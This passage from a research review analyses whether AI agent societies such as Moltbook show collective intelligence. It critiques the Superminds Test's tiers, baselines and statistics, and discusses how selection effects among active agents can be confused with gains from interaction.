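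Factor analysis only compares groups with one another. Adding ten points to every group's score on a task leaves all the correlations unchanged, so the analysis can't show whether groups in general do better or worse than individuals. Woolley and colleagues gave their participants an intelligence test but did not report how each member would have done alone on the group tasks. Their results therefore don't show that any group outperformed its best member.

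*Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of research on human teams, treats the two ideas as separate traditions and calls them "c-factor" and "synergy". Papers on language models often conflate them. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to help human groups through a hidden-profile task, cites the 2010 paper for the premise that a group will judge better than any one person could alone. Li and colleagues describe the single factor correctly in the background to the *Superminds Test*, but then define collective intelligence as beating the best member. They also present as established the claim that *c* depends more on social sensitivity and interaction than on individual ability, which Bates and Gupta dispute.

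### What a study of agent groups would need

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested for a general factor in groups of AI agents. Testing for one would require many separate groups, varied tasks and a separate measure of each member's ability.

Moltbook can't be used to compare separate groups, because the whole site is a single society and its submolts share many of the same agents. A laboratory could run hundreds of teams cheaply, but the teams would have to vary in their models, instructions or interaction structure, because two teams that each consist of four copies of the same model with the same instructions differ mainly by chance.

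In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley recommends sampling four types of task: generating ideas, choosing an answer, negotiating between conflicting interests and carrying out a coordinated action. The tasks should also differ in how closely members must work together. For example, people can write the chapters of a book separately, but to make a hiring decision they need to combine what each of them knows. Exam questions, HiddenBench and the Moon exercise all require choosing an answer, so a general factor drawn from those three alone might reflect only how well a group chooses answers.

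Measuring the members separately matters even more for agents than for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 language models, each working alone on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, compared with the 30–50% typical of human intelligence tests. A team of strong models will therefore tend to beat a team of weak ones on almost any task, even if the agents never read each other's messages. Teams built from different models would very likely show a general factor for this reason alone. To test whether interaction contributes anything, researchers could vary only how the same models interact, or check whether the teams' general factor still predicts results after controlling for solo scores.

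Several recent studies meet some of these requirements. Pappu and colleagues measured members' accuracy separately and used several tests, but they changed the make-up of the teams between tests, so their results can't show whether the same team does well on all of them. *The Power of Personality* (2025) compared the same teams across tasks. One team did well on most of the closed questions but poorly on the ARC-Challenge science test, while another did best on a different science test and lagged elsewhere. With so few teams, this uneven pattern doesn't rule out a general factor. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) covers 13 open models in teams of up to 30 and examines how the effect of adding agents depends on the type of task.

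*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) shows a more basic obstacle. If discussion doesn't change agents' answers on a task, their scores can only reflect what they brought to it. The study simulated a social network of 100 agents and measured their collective intelligence on two kinds of task, estimating World Bank statistics and choosing between two candidates in a hidden-profile problem. The agents' private estimates of the statistics barely moved during the discussion, so the measure could not distinguish the experimental conditions.

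*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent to the human research. It tested 19 models on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information, taking the initiative and handling conflict. Each model worked in a small team with a scripted teammate that caused a problem, for example by holding back a key fact. A model's score counted only the tasks it could solve alone when it had all the facts. The study scored individual models, not groups, so it can't reveal a *c* factor, but it does test whether teamwork takes more than individual capability.

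A model's general capability predicted much of its overall teamwork score, whereas members' intelligence was only weakly linked to *c* in the 2010 studies. This may be partly because the 19 models probably differ in ability far more than the human volunteers did. Models with nearly the same capability still differed by up to 11 points as teammates. The eight skills also did not all rise together. Nemotron 3 Ultra had the highest score for handling conflict, 53%, but scored zero for taking the initiative, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8% for handling conflict and 72% for taking the initiative. The conflict score partly rewards stubbornness, since a model got half marks for holding firm even if it failed to reach the best deal.

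## A hierarchy of preconditions, tested on a live society

Moltbook has no separate groups to compare, but researchers can post tasks on the site and see how its agents respond. Li and colleagues did this in early 2026 for the *Superminds Test*. They divided group capability into three levels, each of which should depend on the one below it, and wrote a different kind of post to test each. If the society fails at the top level, its results on the lower levels should show where the failure begins.

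### Three tiers and three kinds of post

Li and colleagues call the levels tiers and number them from the top:

- Tier I is joint reasoning, in which agents together solve a problem that none of them can reliably solve alone.
- Tier II is information synthesis, in which an agent combines facts that other agents have posted.
- Tier III is basic interaction, in which an agent reads what another has written and gives a fitting reply.

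Tiers II and III are preconditions for higher group abilities. Agents can't combine the facts in one another's messages unless they can take those messages in, and they can't build an argument together unless they can combine facts.

The researchers tested each tier with probing agents, which are accounts that they controlled. A probing agent posts a task on the live site and then takes no further part in the discussion. Regular agents are free to answer or ignore it, and only their comments count towards the result. Every task has a known answer, so a second language model can grade the comments.

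For Tier I, the probing agents posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer is six. (The paper gives this as an example from mathematics, so its breakdown of results by subject may not be entirely reliable.)

The Tier II tasks were 103 school arithmetic problems that the researchers had split between a post and its comments. In one, a probing agent asks for a girl's total basketball score over four years and says that the other facts are in the comments. In three comments, probing agents add that she has been on the team for four years, plays 40 games a year and scores 21 points a game. A regular agent needs the post and all three comments to work out that 4 × 40 × 21 = 3,360.

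Tier III used 50 counting games. A typical post asks agents to count together in threes, gives 3 as the first number, and allows one number per comment. The first agent to reply should write 6, the next 9, and so on. Li and colleagues based the games on the psychologist Herbert Clark's idea that people can act together only if they have common ground, meaning some shared knowledge of what has already been said.

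### How the test marks a discussion

Each Tier I question gets two marks. Let *Q* be the set of questions and $C_q$ the comments on question *q*. The two scores are

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{individual}} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : \text{some comment in } C_q \text{ is correct}\}|}{|Q|}$$

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{joint}} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : C_q \text{ as a whole is correct}\}|}{|Q|}.$$

For individual accuracy, the judge looks at each comment separately, and a question counts if at least one comment is right. For joint accuracy, it reads the whole thread and decides whether the participants together reach the right answer. If one agent correctly picks option D and two others settle on B, the question would normally count towards individual accuracy but not joint accuracy. A question can also count towards joint accuracy alone, because the judge's instructions allow credit when partial contributions combine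 into the right answer, even if no single comment contains it.

A discussion that misses the answer might still contain useful ideas. To measure this, Li and colleagues gave the thread to a separate model *M* and checked whether it then did better on the question:

$$\Delta_{\text{help}}^{M} = \text{Acc}\big(M(q \oplus C_q^{*})\big) - \text{Acc}\big(M(q)\big).$$

Here $C_q^{*}$ is the thread without any comments that state an answer, and ⊕ means the model sees the thread along with the question. Removing the answers prevents the model from copying one. A positive value means the discussion helped.

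The Tier II score is the share of regular agents' comments that give the right answer. It excludes posts that nobody answers, which count as wrong in Tier I.

### The results

Regular agents ignored most of the posts.

| Tier | Posts | Posts with no comments | Posts with comments | Comments | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: exam questions | 2,158 | 2,123 (98.4%) | 35 | 111 | in 4 threads |
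| II: split arithmetic | 103 | 93 (90.3%) | 10 | 17 | 11 comments |
| III: counting games | 50 | 35 (70.0%) | 15 | 17 | 6 comments |

Across all 2,158 exam questions, individual accuracy was 0.19% (four questions) and joint accuracy was 0.14% (three questions). Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Li and colleagues describe the society as roughly 100 times worse than a single model, but most of that gap comes from counting unanswered questions as wrong.

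The 35 questions with comments allow a fairer comparison. At least one comment was right on 11.4% of them, and the thread as a whole was right on 8.6%. Answering alone, GPT-5.2 scored 14.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20.0%.

Most of the comments were poor. The judge classed 76.5% of the 111 comments as superficial or irrelevant, often because they offered praise or interest without attempting the problem. It found correct reasoning in 3.6% and useful partial reasoning in another 5.4%. Of the 78 comments on mathematics questions, one contained correct reasoning.

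The few agents that took up the Tier II problems did much better. Of the 17 comments, 12 were attempts to solve the problem, and 11 of those were right. All 12 used facts from the probing agents' comments. In the counting games, six of the 17 comments gave the right next number, ten were off-topic or spam, and one used the wrong format.

Li and colleagues concluded that sparse, shallow interaction held the society back more than any limits in the individual agents' ability did.

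### Shallow threads across the site

To check whether their own posts were unusual, Li and colleagues also examined ordinary Moltbook discussions. They measured thread depth, where a comment on a post has depth 1, a reply to that comment has depth 2, and so on. Average depth stayed close to 1 however popular the post was, and was no more than 1.5 even for the most upvoted posts. Popular posts attracted more agents, up to 9.8 different repliers on average, but those agents seldom answered one another.

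A judge also rated the replies from 0 (spam) to 5 (builds on the post with evidence or a new idea). Most scored between 0 and 2, meaning they were spam, stock phrases such as "Great post!", or on-topic comments that added nothing. Substantial replies were rare even under the most popular posts.

Other studies also found shallow threads. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 519,297 threads with at least one comment. In 85.6% of them, no comment got a reply, and only 0.5% reached a depth of 3. In 91.4%, the original poster never commented. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), the average comment in Moltbook's first three and a half days had a depth of 1.07. The 34,730 threads covered in *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), from around the first week, were also brief, lasting about four minutes on average.

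Human forums look different. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, cites research that found an average depth of 2 to 4 in human threads. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit by counting patterns of comments among three users. The pattern in which one user comments on two others, who neither reply nor interact with each other, was much more common on Moltbook. Most of the remaining patterns, including those with replies in both directions, were more common on Reddit.

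These depth figures may be slightly too low because Moltbook's data interface does not return long, branching threads in full. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 7,243 heavily commented posts a second time to reduce the problem. The missing comments are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between Moltbook and human forums.

Studies disagree more about whether the comments address the text they reply to. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a model trained to recognise arguments and found that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative link to the text they answered. Ayan compared meanings and found that comments were closer to the posts they answered than would be expected by chance. Both findings can be true, because a comment such as "Great point about memory!" is on topic but neither supports nor disputes anything.

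### What failure at a lower tier proves

The hierarchy is a chain of necessary conditions. If *J* stands for joint reasoning, *S* for information synthesis and *B* for basic interaction, the claim is that

$$J \Rightarrow S \Rightarrow B, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \neg B \Rightarrow \neg S \Rightarrow \neg J.$$

A society that is incapable of basic interaction is also incapable of the other two. But a society could pass the counting test every time and still be very bad at combining facts. The lower tiers can therefore rule out group capability but can never establish it.

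However, the argument is about agents' abilities, and the test records only their behaviour. An agent that ignores a counting game may be able to count but have no reason to join in. A person who ignored the same post on Reddit would not be failing a test of basic interaction. Only failed attempts are direct evidence of inability, and Tier II had just one.

For a society, unlike a single agent, unwillingness may matter as much as inability. If agents never take up a question, the group will not solve it, even if they could have. Better models might help agents that try and fail, but agents that don't try need a reason or an instruction to answer.

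A reply is good evidence that an agent has read something, but agents can also influence one another without replying. An agent could read a post, save a fact from it and use that fact elsewhere, so silence on a public thread doesn't mean that nothing passed between agents.

### Whether the tasks match the tiers

The counting game is a weak test of interaction among agents because the first reply needs only the post. An agent that sees "count in threes, starting from 3" can write 6 without reading any other regular agent's comment, which becomes necessary only from the second reply. The 50 games attracted 17 comments on 15 posts. Fifteen of those comments were the first on their post, and at most two could have followed another regular agent's comment, so the test hardly ever reached the point where agents had to coordinate.

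Tier II is a better test of whether agents read what others write, because the problem cannot be solved from the post alone. The 11 right answers show that some Moltbook agents could read several comments and use them, which is the ability Tier III was meant to isolate. If the counting game in Tier III measured a precondition for Tier II, agents should do at least as well on it. They did worse, with six of 17 comments right compared with 11 of 17 on Tier II, the harder tier. With so few comments, the difference could be chance, but it gives no support to the idea that the counting game measures something more basic.

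Success at Tier II does not show that the society can do more than its members, because the researchers' own accounts posted all three facts and a single regular agent then did the arithmetic. In hidden-profile experiments, agents often failed because they did not share what they knew, but here the researchers' accounts did the sharing for them. An agent that received the same facts in one message would have faced almost the same problem.

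The top tier has the opposite weakness, because a thread can pass without meeting the preconditions. Suppose one strong agent ignores everyone else and answers an exam question correctly, and no other agent comments. The thread counts as correct for joint accuracy, although regular agents did not interact with each other. Comparing the group with single models guards against this. A group that beats the best single model on many questions must have gained something from its size or its interaction, so the quality of that comparison matters a great deal.

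Li and colleagues also compare joint accuracy with individual accuracy. They stress that the joint score never exceeded the individual one, and conclude that the group added nothing to what separate commenters provided. But individual accuracy gives credit if any comment is right, much like the harder of He and colleagues' two standards, which counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. A thread can beat that only by assembling an answer that no single comment contains, and with about three comments per thread, there was little to assemble.

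### Ignored or never seen

When a post has no comments, agents may have read it without replying, or hardly any may have seen it. The reply rates of ordinary posts help show how unusual the probing agents' posts were. Many Moltbook posts are not meant for conversation. Ayan found that 62.8% of the posts from the first two months were transactions, mostly short lines of code that claim units of a digital token. The table excludes these transactions from one row and shows them separately in another.

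| Posts | Share with at least one comment |
|---|---|
| All posts, first 3.5 days (*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*) | 94.6% |
| All posts, 27 January to 9 March (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 40.4% |
| Natural-language posts, 27 January to 29 March (Ayan) | 61.3% |
| Token transactions, 27 January to 29 March (Ayan) | 8.2% |
| Counting games | 30.0% |
| Split arithmetic problems | 9.7% |
| Exam questions | 1.6% |

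The exam questions got comments less often than lines of code that nobody was supposed to answer. General apathy on the site can't explain this, because more than half of ordinary written posts got a comment. Li and colleagues' check on ordinary threads shows that discussions were shallow once they had started, but it doesn't settle why the exam questions failed, which was mainly because discussions did not start.

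Timing may account for part of the gap. Around 5 February, Moltbook changed its instructions so that agents would check the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts with any comment then fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, because new posts increased faster than comments. A task posted in January would have had much less competition than the same task posted in mid-February.

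Of the features Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, the best predictor of whether a post got a comment was its author's karma, a running score that mostly reflects votes on the author's posts. Accounts with more than 1,000 karma got comments on 95.8% of their posts, while new accounts with none were largely invisible. Longer posts also did better, with 84.8% of those with at least 500 words getting a response, compared with 16.6% of those with ten words or fewer. If the probing agents were new accounts, as research accounts often are, other agents may never have come across most of their questions.

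From 25 February, an agent also had to solve a mathematical puzzle before its new post became publicly visible. In the following week, 66.8% of posts were still waiting for approval. Any probing agent's post stuck at this stage would have received no comments, for a reason unrelated to the society's abilities.

The content of the posts probably mattered too, not just their visibility. The counting games were short posts, which usually do badly, yet they got far more replies than the other two kinds, perhaps because a counting game is easier to answer than a question about hummingbird tendons. But the three kinds of post differed in many ways, including number and length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of difficulty.

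A simulation can separate the two explanations more cleanly. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, the post announcing each task carries likes, so it competes for a place in the simulated feed. The researchers also ask every agent privately for its answer before and after the discussion. Comparing the two answers shows whether the discussion affected an agent, even if it said nothing in public. On Moltbook, researchers cannot privately question other people's agents, but they could post each task from both a new and an established account, alongside ordinary questions of similar length, and compare the reply rates.

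### Whether the site's structure is to blame

If agents can combine facts but seldom engage, the cause may be how the site connects them. In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured how equally agents took part in group discussions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Moltbook scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for people talking face to face at a conference. Most Moltbook threads involved several agents, but a few very active accounts dominated them. The researchers concluded that how agents are connected, rather than how capable they are, limits their collective behaviour.

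The measurements support the description of Moltbook better than they support that conclusion. To show that the models don't matter, Lu and colleagues ran 22 of them in small simulated networks. The equality score hardly varied between models, but it had little room to vary because the researchers had fixed who could talk to whom. How the agents used those connections varied greatly. Under identical conditions, almost no agents running GLM-5 adopted a new norm, while almost all those running GPT-5.4 did. Adopting a norm is also different from solving a problem, and the study did not test whether a better-connected group gives better answers.

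Lu and colleagues also report that 93.5% of Moltbook posts received no replies, a far higher share than other studies found. Their data contain 3.16 million comments for a period in which Ayan collected more than 11 million, so many posts may appear to have no replies only because their comments are missing. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* gives the same percentage for comments that received no reply in the first days.

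The site's instructions offer a simpler explanation for at least some of the shallowness. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that until about 1 March, the checklist that agents follow on each visit had no step for checking replies to their own posts, and an agent that never looks for replies won't answer them. The revised list made such replies the top priority. Agents were no more likely to return to their own threads in the next four days, but that is too short a period to show whether the change worked.

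### How much the scores can bear

Li and colleagues treat their two stand-ins for the best member as an upper bound, but they ran both models with reasoning switched off, so neither could work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning makes a large difference on hard questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), GPT-5.2 scores 34.5% on Humanity's Last Exam with reasoning at its maximum, and 45.5% when it can also search the web and run code. The question sets may differ, but that would not explain such a large gap from 7.0%. Moltbook agents can have tools, and their owners can leave reasoning on, so some members may have been much stronger than the supposed upper bound.

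The paper also reports a higher solo score in its helpfulness test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 42.9% of the 35 commented questions without seeing any discussion. Later models do better still on the full exam. Claude Mythos Preview reached 56.8% without tools, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page about that model's results.

A baseline that is too low makes the test too easy to pass. If the Moltbook threads had scored 25%, the society would have appeared to beat its best member, even though one agent with reasoning switched on could have done as well by itself. The threads scored only 8.6%, so the negative result holds despite the error, and a higher baseline would put the society further behind.

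There are also only 35 commented questions, so each is worth 2.9 percentage points, and the difference between 11.4% and 8.6% is a single question. The threads got three questions right, GPT-5.2 got five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. A standard 95% margin of error puts the threads' true score anywhere from about 3% to 22%, and Claude's from about 10% to 36%. These ranges overlap too much to tell whether a Moltbook discussion was worse than Claude alone, but there is no sign it was better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 15 right answers, clearly did better than the threads, though luck may have raised its score a little, since it is the best of nine models on the same questions.

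Even the solo scores changed between runs. GPT-5.2 scored 14.3% in the main comparison on these questions and 8.6% in the helpfulness test, where it faced the same questions with no discussion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 20.0% to 17.1%. Repeating the test can therefore move a model's score by two questions, which is as large as most of the effects in the helpfulness results:

| Model | Right answers alone (of 35) | Right answers with discussion | Change |
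|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 11 | −4 |

Three models gained, one was unchanged and five lost, but the paper's caption lists four gains and four losses. The accompanying text omits the two Gemini models with the largest losses. The text also calls GPT-5 the strongest model without discussion, though Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly twice as many questions right.

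The nine models gave 57 right answers alone and 54 with the discussion threads, out of 315 attempts each time, so on average the threads made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 gave five right answers with the threads, but it also gave five alone in the main comparison, so its gain disappears when compared with that score. A control, such as an equally long thread from an unrelated post, would have made the test more informative, because any extra text can change a model's answer.

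Individual comments may still have helped. When asked what shape results from squaring the coordinates of points on a sphere, GPT-5.1 first answered "ellipsoid". After reading a comment about how squaring distorts shapes, it correctly chose "none of the above". But with scores this unstable, the answer could also have changed just because the model was run again.

Even allowing for these problems, Moltbook showed no group capability on any of the three kinds of task in early 2026. Its agents produced a right answer to four of 2,158 exam questions. The first thing missing was engagement, since most posts never got a comment. The *Superminds Test* can't show whether longer discussions would have produced better answers, because almost none took place. Its scores describe the few agents that chose to reply.

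## Telling a group effect from a sample of active participants

Researchers can observe an open society only through the agents that post or comment, which are not a random sample of its members. Their answers to a task may be good simply because the able agents were the ones that replied.

### Three reasons for good answers

The answers in a thread can be better than the average member's for three reasons:

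- Stronger agents may be more likely to reply (agent selection).
- Agents may reply mainly to the tasks they can do (task selection).
- The agents that reply may do better because they read one another's comments (interaction).

Only interaction between agents can produce group capability. Agent selection and task selection change which answers researchers see, but they don't make any agent better at the task.

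An invented example shows how large the effect of agent selection can be. Suppose a society has 1,000 agents. Of these, 900 are weak and solve a certain kind of task 10% of the time, while 100 are strong and solve it 60% of the time. The average member solves it 15% of the time. A researcher posts a task, and 1% of the weak agents and half of the strong ones reply. That makes 9 replies from weak agents, of which 0.9 are right on average, and 50 from strong agents, of which 30 are right. The success rate among the replies is

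$$\frac{0.9 + 30}{9 + 50} = \frac{30.9}{59} \approx 52\%.$$

The replies are correct about 3.5 times as often as the average member would be, even though no agent has read anything another agent wrote.

The same calculation works for any society. If *p* is an agent's chance of solving the task and *r* is its chance of replying, then

$$\text{success among replies} = \bar{p} + \frac{\text{Cov}(p, r)}{\bar{r}},$$

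where the bars mark averages over all members, and the covariance measures how far ability and replying go together. If they are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the replies represent the society fairly. In the example the covariance is 0.022 and the average chance of replying is 0.059, which adds 37 points to the true average of 15%. Because the reply rate is in the denominator, even a slight link between ability and replying can distort the result badly when few agents reply.

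Now suppose the 59 agents read one another's comments, and their success rate rises to 60%. Interaction has added about 8 points. Someone who compared the thread's success rate with the society's average of 15% would wrongly attribute 45 points to interaction.

Task selection can mislead even if all agents are equally able. Suppose every agent can solve 15% of tasks, and replies to 80% of the tasks it would get right and 5% of those it would get wrong. Out of 1,000 tasks, each agent gives 120 right answers and about 42 wrong ones, so 74% of its replies are right. Skipping tasks it would probably get wrong is useful, but the agent can still solve only 15% of all tasks.

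Counting how often agents reply to one another doesn't measure the gain from interaction. In *Interaction Theater* (2026), 95% of 3.5 million Moltbook comments replied directly to the post rather than to another comment, but the agents that wrote them may still have read earlier comments, and agents that did reply to a comment may have learned nothing from it. To measure the gain, researchers need to compare answers from the same kind of agent with and without access to the thread.

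### Reading the Tier II results

The comments that regular agents left on the split arithmetic problems in Tier II of the *Superminds Test* give three very different success rates.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| If an agent attempts the problem, how likely is it to be right? | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| If an agent comments, how likely is the comment to give the right answer? | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| If someone posts a problem, how likely is the society to solve it? | At most 10 of 103 (10%) |

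The test's official score is 65%. The last row matters most to someone deciding whether a problem is worth posting on Moltbook, and the figure there is at most 10%. The 11 right answers could all have been on just four posts, if the other six answered posts had one wrong comment each. The society may therefore have solved as few as 4% of the problems.

Li and colleagues conclude from these counts that the obstacle is low participation, not the agents' ability. This assumes that the silent agents would have succeeded about as often as the agents that tried. But the agents that tried may have had better models, or owners who told them to be helpful, or they may have tried only when the sum looked easy. Any of these would produce a high success rate even if most silent agents would have failed.

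The silent agents may also be just as able, but a researcher can't tell from the replies. In the invented example, suppose the researcher knew only that 5.9% of the agents had replied and that 52% of the replies were right. The society's average ability could then be anywhere from 3.1%, if every silent agent would have failed, to 97.2%, if every silent agent would have succeeded.

Most of the silent agents could probably have done the arithmetic in Tier II, since multiplying 4, 40 and 21 is easy for most current language models. But Tier II was supposed to test whether agents could open the comments, pick out the relevant facts and use them, and being able to multiply doesn't show that the silent agents would have done this.

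The evidence is weak even for the agents that replied. They succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to nearly 100% for the true success rate. That interval assumes the attempts were independent, and they may not have been. The 12 attempts were on only ten posts, so at least two came after another regular agent's comment and could have copied its answer. One agent could also have made several of the attempts.

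### Who is active on Moltbook

Most accounts on Moltbook have never written anything, so researchers who collect posts and comments can't see them. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied 15,083 accounts from the site's first 12 days and said their results apply only to the "observable active core". Even in this core, about 41% of accounts had posts but no comments in the data, which covered only direct comments on posts. The median time between an account's first and last recorded actions was 2.48 minutes.

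The choice of which accounts to count can reverse a conclusion. As a rule of thumb, 90% of the members of a human community only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% write most of the content. According to *Behind the Prompt* (2026), this rule does not hold on Moltbook. Of the 46,872 agents in its data, 39% had written at most one post, 41% two to five, 14% six to 20, and 7% more than 20. But De Marzo and colleagues counted all registered accounts, and about 88% of those had written nothing, close to the rule's 90%.

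Activity is also very unequal among the agents that do write. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on the same subjects: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and personal confessions. They used every post and comment from 27 January to 9 February 2026, which came to 73,899 on Moltbook and 189,838 on Reddit. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all authors write the same amount and close to 1 when one author writes nearly everything.

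| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5,042 | 81,083 |
| Posts and comments per author | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| Most by one author | 4,219 | 216 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Share written by the top 1% of authors | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Authors active in more than one of the five communities | 33.8% | 0.5% |

The top 1% on Moltbook is about 50 agents. They wrote almost as many of the comments in these communities as the other 5,000 agents combined, so an average over comments largely describes those 50. The contrast with Reddit is partly because Moltbook had just opened and the five communities made up a much larger part of it than their counterparts did of Reddit.

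To avoid mistaking a few agents for a community, *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) excluded any submolt in which the five most prolific authors had written more than half of the replies to other comments. The technology submolt, one of the five that Goyal and colleagues studied, failed this check because five agents had written 78.5% of such replies, and one of them had written 35.6%.

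Most active agents don't stay active for long. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times between 27 January and 9 March, and counted an agent as having stopped if its last action came more than two days before the end of that period. By this measure, 49,891 agents (92.7%) had stopped. An agent that comments once a week could easily be counted as having stopped, but the largest group of stopped agents was last active around 1 or 2 February, five weeks before the data end, so a short break does not explain their silence.

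Some of the agents that stayed act much faster than a personal assistant that checks a forum at each heartbeat. Zerhoudi and colleagues timed the 100 most active agents that were still writing near the end of the period. Of the 545,833 gaps between their actions, 26% were shorter than a second. One agent posted or commented 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which suggests a script sending text in batches. They also found 58,747 cases of one agent leaving five or more comments on another agent's post. The number of comments on a task is therefore a poor guide to how many agents considered it. People may also be operating some of the accounts.

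The mix of active agents also changes over time, which can look like a change in the agents' behaviour. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) divides the site's first three weeks into three phases. Between the first phase and the last, average comments per post fell from 31.7 to 1.7, the number of agents writing posts fell from 32,644 to 6,926, and the tone of the comments became more positive. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tone changed because casual participants left first and more committed ones remained. Following the same agents through all three phases would test whether this explains the change or whether individual agents were learning to get along.

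Moltbook's moderation also affects the sample. Chen and colleagues collected posts on 9 February and again on 16 February, and found that the site had deleted 57,093 posts in between, most of them spam. A researcher who collected data only on the second date would have seen much less spam than the agents had.

### Selection and influence in communities

If the members of a community become more alike, they may have influenced one another, or the membership may have changed. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that researchers generally can't distinguish influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, by observation alone. They also need strong assumptions about the process or good measurements of the relevant traits.

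*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured. Their injuries also change their weight. An observer who doesn't know about the injuries might think that one friend's weight had affected the other's. The paper adds that people who know each other often share surroundings, which can change them in the same way. Agents that read the same feed, or whose underlying model is updated on the same day, could become more alike for this reason.

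*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate selection from influence on Moltbook. It covers 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents in 42 submolts over 18 weeks. A program turned each post into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured how similar these lists were within each submolt every week. Posts grew more alike in 23 submolts, clearly so in 12 of them, and grew clearly less alike in eight others. The site as a whole became slightly more varied.

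The researchers then looked for the cause of the growing similarity. If agents were adapting to their community, those that stayed longest should have converged the most. But agents active in at least ten of the 18 weeks showed no clear convergence in any of the submolts that had converged overall.

Newcomers' posts were similar to others in their submolt from the start. An agent's first post in a submolt had an average similarity of 0.47 to the typical post there, compared with 0.34 to the typical post in a randomly chosen other submolt. This held in 41 of the 42 submolts. Agents whose posts were more typical of their submolt also posted more often and stayed a little longer, an average of 3.69 weeks compared with 3.40 for less typical agents. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities attract and keep similar agents but do not change them much.

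The evidence against gradual adaptation is stronger than the evidence for attraction. An agent that writes a post about a digital currency will naturally put it in that currency's submolt, so its first post will match the community even if the agent has no lasting affinity with it. An agent could also read the submolt before posting and copy its style immediately. The comparison would count this as attraction, even though it would be influence.

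The researchers found that agents' public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in the match. Owners' private instructions may matter much more, but researchers can't see them. Submolts with high turnover converged more slowly, though they might be expected to converge faster if changes in membership drive convergence. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that a community needs a stable core.

Studies disagree about whether Moltbook's communities are distinct. In data up to the end of July, *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* found that submolts differed less from one another than Reddit communities did, and that their content matched their stated themes less and less. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. The 42 submolts in *Attraction, Not Adaptation* may not be typical, because they were all fairly large and active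 and the researchers left out the catch-all "general" submolt.

Communities can also look alike because the same agents write in several of them. Goyal and colleagues trained a program to identify which of the five communities a text came from. It was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit, but a third of the Moltbook agents wrote in more than one of the communities. When the researchers kept only agents that wrote in one, accuracy on Moltbook rose to 80.2%, higher than Reddit's 73.5%, which suggests that the apparent sameness came mostly from this overlap rather than from agents converging on a common way of writing.

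There is also some evidence that individual agents change. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after a post that got many upvotes, and that their writing then drifted away from the character in their profile. It also found that agents converged on the norms of their communities. These findings conflict with the study of socialization by Li and colleagues, who found that agents did not adapt to votes. The rise in posting could have a simpler cause, since an agent in a busy spell writes more posts and so is more likely to write a popular one. Researchers could test whether votes change what agents do by assigning upvotes at random.

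None of these studies measured ability, but ability could follow the same pattern as style. If agents with strong models gathered in a mathematics submolt and weaker ones stopped posting there, the submolt's answers would improve for months without any agent learning from another.

### Separating interaction from selection

Several changes to the design of a test would help, though most need the cooperation of the site or of the agents' owners.

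The simplest approach is to log which agents saw each task. Researchers could then calculate the reply rate among agents that saw it, and distinguish posts that nobody saw from posts that many agents saw but didn't answer. Moltbook's public data contain posts, comments and vote totals but no record of who read what, so only the site could provide such a log. Even then, the log would show only that the site had sent an agent a page, not whether the model used it. It also wouldn't show how well the silent agents would have done.

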